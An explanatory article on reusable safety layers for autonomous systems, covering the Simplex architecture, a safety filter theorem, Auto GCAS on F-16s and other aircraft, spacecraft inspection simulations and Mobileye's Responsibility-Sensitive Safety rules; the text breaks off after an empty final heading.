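# Reusable Safety Layers for Autonomous Systems: Formal Rules and Learned Monitors

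## What a safety layer is and what it needs from the system it guards

A safety layer is a module, separate from the main controller of an autonomous system, that checks proposed actions while the system runs and overrides the unsafe ones. The main controller carries out the task and can be a human pilot, a conventional program, or a learned neural network policy. Engineers also call the layer "run time assurance" or a "safety filter", depending on their field. They use one when they cannot show in advance that the main controller will always act safely, as is usually the case with learned policies and people.

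Building a safety layer takes a lot of work, much of it specific to one machine. It would be convenient to reuse one layer on aircraft, cars, robot arms and perhaps software agents. How widely a layer can be reused depends on what information it needs about the system it guards, which can be determined fairly exactly from theory.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review safety methods in robotics in *The Safety Filter* and find the same three parts in designs that look quite different. The monitor checks whether a state or a proposed action is safe. The fallback is the action or policy, such as braking, that the layer uses to keep the system safe when it overrides the main controller. The intervention is the override itself. In the simplest version, the layer switches from the main controller to the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*,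 a tutorial for control engineers, warn that the layer can switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. One remedy is to keep the fallback running until some release condition holds. Another is to replace the proposed action with the nearest safe one, so that the correction is gradual.

### The Simplex architecture

The split between a trusted part and an untrusted part goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to address the risk of upgrading control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a process improvement even though it had worked in a pilot plant. The line manager did not want another change to the control code because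 the last one had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

The standard protection at the time was to run several copies of the software and let them vote, which does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new ones, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Simplex lets new code run the plant while a trusted unit can take back control. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running and add any bugs they liked, and the new code could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

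Sha made the general case in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in class slides of the same title. More complex software has more bugs, and a company has limited effort to spend on removing them. If it splits one team into three and each writes its own version, each version gets a third of the effort. In Sha's model, a vote among the three is nearly always less reliable than a single program that gets all the effort. Sha therefore argues for putting the effort into a small core that engineers can verify, and letting that core guard the critical functions.

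Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified module stops it from adding, deleting or changing any item and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list always comes out correctly sorted, even if a person does the rearranging in place of the fast program.

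Steering commands are harder to check than lists, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the correct one. Sha's solution is for the layer to check only whether the simple controller can still handle the state after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The new controller is supposed to fly the aircraft only where the second one could keep it stable.

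### The failure set and the safe set

The failure set contains the states that the system must never reach, such as a collision. A monitor that detected only these states would act too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything and is therefore outside the failure set. Foo makes the same point about Sha's switching rule with the example of a car, which cannot avoid a crash if it starts braking just before it touches the wall.

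The monitor needs the safe set, meaning the states from which some available policy can avoid the failure set at all future times. A standard way to avoid checking every future time is to find a set of states that does not overlap the failure set and within which some policy can always keep the system. A system that starts in such a set can stay safe forever, so the monitor only has to check at each step that the system does not leave it.

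It is easy to find some part of the safe set, since a robot standing still in an empty spot stays safe by never moving, but much harder to find a part large enough to work in. Hsu and colleagues report that the general numerical method for computing the whole set stops being practical at about six continuous state variables. Most practical layers therefore use a smaller set and forbid some safe actions. For example, early self-driving prototypes sometimes took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge they classed as safe.

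### The safety filter theorem

Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers a broad class of these designs. Let x be the true state of the system and η what the layer knows about that state from its sensors. Let u be an action, and let d stand for everything the model of the system leaves out, including wind, worn motors and plain modelling error. The theorem assumes that d always stays within a known set D. F is the failure set and π is the fallback. Ω is the set of all η from which π keeps the system out of F forever, for every d in D. The monitor Δ gives a number to each pair of η and u, and the intervention φ turns the proposed action into the one that the machine carries out. Two conditions have to hold:

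The monitor computes a value Δ(η, u) from the system's current information η and a proposed action u. If Δ(η, u) ≥ 0, then η rules out that the state x is in the failure set F now, and the next η will be in the set Ω for every disturbance d in D.

Layer: if Δ(η, π(η)) ≥ 0, then Δ(η, φ(η, u)) ≥ 0 for every u.

The theorem then reads:

If Δ(η₀, π(η₀)) ≥ 0 at the start, then xₖ stays outside F at every step k ≥ 0, whatever the main controller proposes and whatever values d takes in D.

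If the monitor approves the fallback at the start, and the layer never allows an action that would make the fallback unavailable, the system stays safe whatever the main controller does. At the start, the fallback passes the check, so the layer has at least one safe action to output. Any action it outputs leaves the system in Ω, where the fallback still works, so the layer also has a safe action at the next step, and at every step after that. The fallback only has to remain available, even if the system never uses it.

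The result holds for any main controller because its conditions do not depend on the controller. The monitor must never pass an unsafe action, but it may reject any number of safe ones. Even a layer that permits nothing except standing still meets the conditions, so they do not ensure that the system is useful.

Sha wanted engineers to verify the fallback controller before the system ran. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) The main controller proposes one command, and an unverified fallback controller extends it into a sequence. The monitor simulates the sequence on a model and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout the sequence and forever after. If the sequence passes, the layer stores it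 and carries out its first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the layer carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed. Engineers still have to trust the monitor, the model and an initial safe sequence, but they don't have to trust either controller.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this in simulation. Twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected ten proposals, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units, when the minimum allowed was 1.7. They also took neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft and ran them on groups of simulated F-16s. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near miss. With the layer set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft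 and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. However, the monitor predicted the motion with the same model that simulated the aircraft. A real F-16 would depart from that model, so the layer would need a larger margin.

### Five things the layer needs

The theorem takes five things as given, and all of them belong to the particular system.

1. A state estimate. The layer has to know where the system is and how it is moving, or at least have a range that certainly contains the truth. Hidden objects are the typical difficulty. If a parked van blocks the view, the layer has to treat the space behind it as possibly occupied.

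2. A model of the system's motion, with bounds on its error. If the real error exceeds the bounds, the proof no longer applies. If the bounds are very wide, hardly any action passes. In some fields a precise model does not exist; Foo mentions chemical plants, where engineers may have to find the safe region by experiment.

3. A failure set. Someone has to write down what must never happen in terms that a computer can check. This is the core of the specification, the precise statement of what counts as safe for a given system. Hitting a wall is easy to express this way and frightening a passenger is not.

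4. A fallback. There has to be something safe to do from every state in which the layer might step in, including the state at switch-on.

5. Authority over the actuators. The layer's command has to be the one that reaches the motors or brakes, in time and with enough force. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part.

These five items are a checklist for any claim that a safety layer is reusable. For each item, either the new system already supplies it or someone has to build it.

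Together they also define the operating domain, the conditions under which designers intend the system or its guarantee to work. Hsu and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee only rules out a specified class of failures under stated conditions, though critics often take it for a promise of absolute safety. In one of their examples, a robot explores an unmapped building and takes an action only if it can still brake to a stop afterward within space it has already seen to be free. The robot provably never hits anything, as long as it knows its own position and the building is static. If a person walks across the corridor, the second assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

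### A worked example: stopping distance

Take a vehicle heading straight for a wall, with braking as its fallback. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the distance covered while braking. The vehicle is in the safe set as long as the wall is at least d away. Hobbs and colleagues work out the same set for a deceleration of 1 and no delay, so only v²/2 is left. The monitor's job is to ask, before each action, whether the vehicle could still stop in time afterwards.

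For example, a warehouse robot that moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.2 m before it brakes and 2 m while braking, so it needs 2.2 m to stop. A car that moves at 20 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 10 m before it brakes and about 33 m while braking, so it needs about 43 m.

The same formula works for the robot and the car, but each needs its own numbers. With the robot's 2.2 m threshold, the car would hit the wall at full speed, because it travels 10 m before its brakes take effect. With the car's threshold, the robot could hardly move in a warehouse aisle. Even for one car, the numbers depend on the operating domain. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration to 3 m/s², its stopping distance rises to about 77 m, so a layer that has to work in the rain must use the wet-road figure or measure the grip.

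A fixed-wing aircraft cannot use the formula because it cannot stop in the air. Its fallback has to be a motion it can safely continue. Hobbs and colleagues mention loitering in circles for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. These fallbacks require a different calculation.

### Proof, hand-written rules and learned monitors

There are three main ways to decide what the monitor should accept. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification. Engineers can compute safe sets with reachability analysis or barrier functions, or derive the monitor's code from a proof. A proof covers every case within the model, including untested ones, but Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is invalid if the real system departs significantly from the model.

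A hand-written rule pairs a condition with a response, with or without a proof behind it. For example, a lift's doors must stay shut while it is moving. Such rules need few resources and no training data, and anyone can read and debate them. But they cover only what their writers thought of, and they can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter a forbidden zone. A layer with a separate rule for each danger may pull up first and fly into the zone, and whether that is acceptable depends on the zone.

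Engineers train a learned monitor on data to classify states or actions as safe or unsafe, or to score their risk. Its main advantage is that it can use inputs such as camera images, for which nobody knows how to write the rule. Hsu and colleagues find such monitors useful in practice but stress that they come with no guarantee. A statistical guarantee is possible if the conditions in training and in use come from the same distribution, but moving the monitor to a new system puts that in doubt. A monitor that learns only from whether a crash happened also needs examples of crashes, so its builders need a good simulator or records of past accidents.

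Engineers can combine the three. The stopping-distance rule is short enough to write by hand and has a proof. A neural network can propose the fallback while a monitor checks each proposal by simulation, as in the F-16 experiment, so the guarantee does not depend on the network. The combination is weaker when a network supplies the state estimate, because even a proven braking rule will allow the vehicle to drive into a wall that the network failed to detect.

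### Three degrees of reuse

In the easiest kind of reuse, engineers replace only the main controller and keep the same machine and safety layer. Audience members did this at the 1995 pendulum demonstration. All five items on the checklist stay the same and the theorem already covers the new controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues note, engineers do not have to repeat the verification. They still want some confidence in the main controller. A bad one may trigger the fallback so often that the machine gets nothing done.

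It is harder to move the layer to another machine of the same kind, such as from one model of car to another. For robots, this usually means a new embodiment, the robot's physical form, with its links, joints and motors. The failure set and the type of fallback often stay the same, but the model, its error bounds and the delays usually have to be measured again, and the guarantee is only as good as those measurements.

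The most ambitious kind of reuse moves the layer to another domain, for example from ground vehicles to aircraft or from robots to software, where any of the five items may need replacing. Mehmood and colleagues did this on a small scale when they moved from planar robots to F-16s. The architecture and its proof stayed the same, but the model of motion and the backup controller were new. The starting fallback changed from standing still to flying in circles forever. The test for "safe forever after" changed too. The robots' final straight paths must never cross, while each aircraft must be nearly level and every pair must have been moving apart for several seconds.

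## Ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets and its transfer to other aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety layer for fighter jets. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, pulls up and then returns control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research by the company, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). NASA later adapted it for a model aeroplane and for light aircraft, so its history shows how much of a working safety layer can be reused on a different aircraft.

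The system deals with one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such accidents account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, or nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 went into a dive. It fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

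### The recovery, step by step

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe ground-collision avoidance as a chain of modules that starts with data on the aircraft's state, the surrounding air and the terrain. One module scans the relevant terrain and reduces it to a simpler profile. Another uses a model of the aircraft to predict the path it would follow if it began a recovery now. Both modules allow for error. The next module compares the predicted path with the terrain profile and calculates how long the aircraft can wait before a recovery would bring it too close to the ground. When that time runs out, the system checks its data for faults and commands the recovery.

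The system always recovers the aircraft in the same way, by rolling it until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5g (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). The system warns the pilot first. According to NASA, if the pilot does nothing, the system locks the controls, flies the manoeuvre and returns full control once the aircraft has cleared the nearby terrain.

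The monitor never computes the whole safe set. As in Simplex, it only checks whether one known fallback would still work from the current state. A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, takes t seconds to roll level and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity. The height it loses is roughly

h = vt sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

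where g is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots (206 m/s), with one second to roll and a 5g pull, loses about 460 metres, or 1,500 feet. A light aircraft in the same dive at 120 knots (62 m/s) that can pull only 2g loses about 160 metres. If engineers left the jet's 5g in the formula, the layer would allow the light aircraft only about 70 metres and it would hit the ground.

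Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Machine learning would be of little use, because engineers can measure how an F-16 manoeuvres, survey the terrain in advance and define the failure set by height above the ground. Engineers also need to be able to verify the safety layer, because nobody can verify the pilot. Hobbs and Li therefore want the layer to be a "white box", a system whose inner workings engineers fully know. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, pilots also know what the aircraft will do when the system takes over.

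### Why it acts later than a pilot would

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a layer that took over whenever they came near the ground would spoil their training and could endanger them in combat. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions, the system's actual purpose, last.

To meet the second requirement, Auto GCAS waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up, so an alert pilot should rarely experience it. Hobbs and Li cite a study of pilots' trust in which one pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The safety filter theorem allows a layer to reject any number of safe actions, but it assumes the layer stays on.

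The later the system acts, the less room there is for errors in the terrain data, the position or the predicted path. The designers could let it act late because they had an accurate model of the F-16. On an aircraft that engineers know less well, they have to widen the margins, which brings back the needless interventions that pilots dislike. A version adapted to another aircraft can therefore fail because pilots turn it off, even if it is safe.

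### The service record

Before the ground-collision avoidance system entered service, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s carried the system.

The newest public figure is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave it in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had published the same numbers in June 2023, in Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, so either there were no further confirmed saves in those three and a half years or the company has not updated its count. The count covers only F-16s, but Popular Science's *How software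 saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the software probably also saved an F-22 in June 2020 after its pilot became disoriented in poor visibility.

The dozen aircraft saved are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not give a success rate. The count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and occasions when it took control unnecessarily. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 ground-collision deaths, but this figure is not a record of its performance in service. In 2016, the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*.

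### Other jets and other pilots

The ground-collision avoidance layer was installed only on F-16s with digital flight-control computers, since it has to be able to command the controls. According to *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the installation changed the data-transfer equipment and the software of both the flight-control computer and the mission computer. In 2016, the test squadron was working on a hybrid flight-control computer to run such digital applications on older F-16s.

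The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. That June a test pilot flew an F-35C low through West Virginia to confirm, according to Castrejon, that the software gave no false collision warnings close to the ground. DVIDS expects the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. AFRL's announcements describe the F-35 system as the same technology on a second aircraft and do not list which modules engineers kept. The hazard and the basic method clearly carried over, but the model of the aircraft's manoeuvres and the connection to its flight controls could not have, because they are specific to the F-16.

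The US Navy is only now adding ground-collision avoidance to its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026. The F-16 got it twelve years earlier, although the hazard and the kind of vehicle are the same. Budgets and military priorities presumably explain some of the delay, so it is a poor measure of how hard the engineering was.

Moving a safety layer to a new pilot on the same aircraft is easier than moving it to a new aircraft. The X-62A, an F-16 modified for research, carries a separate layer called Guardrails, made by 3Laws Robotics, that keeps the aircraft within set limits on location, altitude and g-force. Aerospace America reports that human test pilots tried to break these limits in flight and could not. In 2025, 3Laws and the Air Force Test Pilot School connected the same system to an AI pilot in simulation, where it kept the aircraft safe even during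 unsafe manoeuvres. A layer should be able to do this if it does not depend on how the main controller works.

### A model aeroplane and light aircraft

NASA's engineers had long described Auto GCAS as modular but had flown it only on an F-16. Skoog told DIY Drones that this was why the team decided to try it on a very different aircraft. They chose a radio-controlled hobby plane with a wingspan of under ten feet. Chief engineer Jack Ryan said in sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You’re Looking For?* (2011) that the aim was to show that the software would work on such a plane as well as on a fighter worth millions.

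The team turned the software into an Android app and connected a smartphone on board to the plane's autopilot. Air Cache (2012) reports that in the last two test flights, the plane made five automatic fly-ups and ridge crossings over mountains near Edwards Air Force Base in California. Skoog said the system consistently started its recoveries close to the last possible moment. It did so even when the plane lost contact with the ground station just as it needed to avoid the mountain. Five recoveries show that the transfer is possible but are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

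The team kept the sequence of modules, from terrain scan to recovery. They replaced the computer and the connection to the autopilot, and the predictions had to fit a small propeller plane. The fallback also changed, because a small plane may not be able to outclimb a ridge, while a fast jet can trade speed for height and climb over most obstacles. The new version could therefore turn away from the terrain as well as pull up, as NASA's *DROID* notes. With more than one possible manoeuvre, the monitor has to predict a path for each and start the recovery while at least one can still avoid the terrain.

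Between 2012 and 2017, NASA restructured the software so that engineers could adapt it more easily to any type of vehicle. According to Skoog in *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, the two main principles are that each module handles a single safety function and that the model of the vehicle's performance is separate from the rest of the software. The resulting system, iGCAS (improved GCAS), also uses compressed elevation data for the whole globe, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2016). NASA reports that in 2019 the team connected iGCAS to a commercial avionics unit and began flying it on a Lancair, a small private aircraft.

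### Several hazards in one layer

Ground collisions are easier to design for than midair collisions because the ground does not move, every aircraft can use the same map, and there is nearly always empty air to escape into. Other aircraft are harder to avoid because they move and their pilots make their own decisions. AFRL and its partners built a second system, Auto ACAS, to avoid other aircraft, and then Auto ICAS, which combines ground and midair collision avoidance. AFRL reported that one technical gap, in the data link, was keeping Auto ICAS out of service. The Pentagon had projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone.

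NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is software meant to host many safety functions on many kinds of aircraft. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog explains that a single monitor for every hazard would be as hard to certify as the AI system it guards, so EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard. It has monitors for terrain and other aircraft, and NASA planned others for forbidden airspace and forced landings.

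Separate monitors can conflict, as hand-written rules can. Each monitor therefore calculates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A central switch, which NASA calls the Moral Compass, gives control to the monitor for which those consequences would be worst. A separate set of rules determines how much weight each kind of consequence gets. NASA's rules put human safety before property and property before the mission, so a drone may have to crash to avoid an aircraft with people in it. A regulator could change the weights or vary them by location, such as between a desert and a city.

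The switch selects what controls the aircraft, but it does not ensure that a safe action exists. If the turn that avoids the mountain leads into another aircraft, EVAA prevents the worse accident but may still hit the other aircraft. The safety filter theorem gives a stronger guarantee for a single hazard with a working fallback.

To adapt the F-16 software for EVAA, the team "had to refashion each of these algorithms" to suit other aircraft, Skoog said in NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. Much of the code was then shared, and by 2021 the same collision-avoidance code handled terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace. Skoog estimated that the team could add weather avoidance in simulation in under four weeks if it had the weather data.

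*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) describes an interface, called a coupler, that handles the details of each aircraft. The monitors request a manoeuvre, and the coupler translates the request into commands for the existing autopilot. For each new aircraft, engineers write a coupler, connect the sensors and then have the software fly its avoidance manoeuvres on a pilot's command. They record how much space each manoeuvre takes and build the prediction model from the results. They also need an autopilot they can trust, because it becomes part of the fallback.

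The team planned to flight-test EVAA on the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically, but the pandemic kept them from completing the tests, so they tested it on several types of aircraft in a simulator instead. NASA reports that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. In rural and wilderness areas, it chose emergency landing sites as well as or better than human pilots could by eye. NASA has since delivered the software to other agencies, as Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*. NASA also lists submersibles, trains and deep-space craft as possible applications, but EVAA's test results all come from aircraft. The evidence that EVAA is general is its sensible design and good simulator results, which are much weaker support than Auto GCAS's years in service.

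### The same approach in orbit

Kerianne Hobbs, who worked on Auto GCAS at AFRL, has since applied run time assurance to spacecraft. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulate five 12 kg spacecraft, called deputies, that inspect a larger mission's stationary craft, called the chief. The simulation reuses only the architecture of Auto GCAS, not its software.

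The limits are more varied than in ground-collision avoidance. Deputies must not hit the chief or each other, and they must stay within 1,000 metres of the chief. They must keep below 1 m/s along each axis and slow down further as they approach. A deputy must not point its sensor at the Sun, and it must stay where it could turn the sensor toward another deputy without pointing it at the Sun. If a deputy loses power, it must be able to drift for 500 seconds without a collision. There is also a limit on fuel.

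For everything except fuel, the layer uses the gradual kind of correction and looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed. If u_des is the proposed command, the layer solves this problem at each step:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² over all available commands u, subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Here x is the state, f describes how the craft moves without thrust, and g describes how thrust affects its motion. The function hᵢ is positive while the craft is within limit i and zero at the limit. The first term is the rate at which hᵢ would change under the command u. The term α(hᵢ) shrinks to zero at the limit, so the craft may approach a limit from far away but cannot cross it.

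The function for avoiding collisions with the chief uses the same braking formula. The deputy's distance from the chief, minus 10 metres to account for the size of the two craft, must be at least v²/2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration that the thrusters can always provide despite orbital motion. With the study's values, a is about 0.08 m/s², so a deputy closing at 1 m/s needs a little over 6 metres to stop.

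The layer treats fuel differently because every correction uses some, so a strict fuel limit could stop it from enforcing the other limits. When a deputy is about to exceed its fuel budget, the layer switches to a fallback that steers it into a parking orbit around the chief, where it can stay without using fuel. The deputy will not hit the chief there, but it may break some of the other limits.

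Dunlap and colleagues first used a main controller designed to break the limits, and the safety layer enforced all of them. They then ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each from random safe starting positions, with no commands from a main controller. They did this for a centralized design, in which one layer controls all five deputies, and a decentralized design, in which each deputy has its own layer that receives the others' positions but not their planned actions. A run counted as a failure if any deputy broke a limit or if a layer could find no command that met all the limits.

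The centralized layer succeeded in all 2,000 runs and the decentralized one in 90.95 percent of them. All 181 failures involved the rule about looking toward another deputy without facing the Sun. The formula for that rule assumes that each deputy can move out of the way with full acceleration. A deputy that must also satisfy a conflicting limit may not be able to, but the decentralized design still computes the other deputies' commands as if it could. The centralized layer accounts for all the conflicts at once and adjusts every deputy's commands together. When Dunlap and colleagues repeated the same runs without that rule, the decentralized layer also succeeded in all of them.

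If the runs count as independent samples, 2,000 successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 670. Hobbs and Li give the requirement for civil aircraft electronics as roughly one catastrophic fault in a billion. The simulations also leave out spacecraft rotation and assume that each deputy has access to every position.

The 181 failures involve a problem that Auto GCAS avoids by design. Each formula worked as long as the deputy could use its full thrust to satisfy it, but the guarantee failed when two formulas needed the same thrust in different directions. An F-16 pulling away from the ground has only one limit to satisfy and can use its full ability to maneuver to do so. The dozen aircraft Auto GCAS has saved are good evidence that a safety layer can protect different jets from one hazard once engineers have fitted it to each of them, but they provide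 very little evidence about whether a layer can handle many hazards at once.

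## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driving

Auto GCAS protects aircraft from hitting the ground, which stays still. A car also has to avoid other cars, whose drivers can cause a crash however carefully it drives. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for this problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the rules and proves what they guarantee.

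"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an alternative to showing safety by driving test miles. By its figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours, and the public would probably expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about thirty billion miles, and the test would have to restart after any change to the planning software. A fixed rule that checks every plan can stay the same when the planner changes.

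### Five rules and a narrower goal

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

These rules cannot prevent every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. RSS therefore aims only for the car never to cause a crash and to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based this aim on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. In effect, they narrowed the failure set from all collisions to those the car causes.

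### The following distance

For the first rule, suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The safe distance is the gap that just lets it stop in time:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, including its acceleration during the response time, and the last is the distance the front car covers while braking.

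Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response, and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car. The rear car travels 10.25 m before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m, while the front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is about 40 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance is only 22 m. The value for the front car matters as well:

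| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | no limit (it stops dead) | 47.0 m |

At this speed, 40 m is a gap of two seconds, which learner drivers are usually advised to leave, and 22 m is a gap of 1.1 seconds. If every car is 5 m long, a lane can carry about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,700 at the shorter one. The proof holds for both distances, so much of the judgement about safety lies in the choice of parameters.

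Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for B covers more of the drivers on the road but makes the car overly cautious, and that with no limit at all, traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, and they accept different values for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Intel, Mobileye's majority owner, offers an open software library for RSS. Its *Parameter Discussion* calls the library's values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

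To use RSS on another model of car, engineers therefore keep the formula and measure the brakes and response time again. The response time can also change on the same car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. If the connection adds a tenth of a second, the distance in the example grows from 22 m to almost 25 m.

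### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the cars must then make a proper response. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B.

The proof is similar to that of the safety filter theorem. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and it cannot hit the front car without first entering a dangerous situation. When it enters one, the gap still equals the safe distance, which is by definition enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops safely, and the same argument applies again.

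A second formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts too close to its neighbour has to stop moving sideways, while one that comes up too close behind another has to brake.

When many cars are nearby, the layer works out the response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these responses never conflict on a road where all lanes run in parallel. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once, like the simulated spacecraft that needed the same thrust in two directions. At junctions, where routes cross, the responses can conflict, so RSS needs further definitions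 for right of way.

Under RSS, no collisions occur on parallel lanes if all cars respond properly at all times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and extend the claim to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. The claim assumes that everyone behaves properly, including human drivers who do not know RSS. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic but uses the rules to work out who was responsible for a simulated crash.

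For a single car, RSS fits the Simplex architecture well. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the monitor checks the RSS distance, and the proper response is the fallback. The layer returns control to the main controller once the distance is safe by some margin. The main controller can also be a person. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up paper, proposes a version of RSS for human-driven cars that brakes mildly. Mobileye expects most drivers to accept this and would let the rest switch it off, as Auto GCAS's designers feared pilots would do with their system.

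### Tests on recorded traffic

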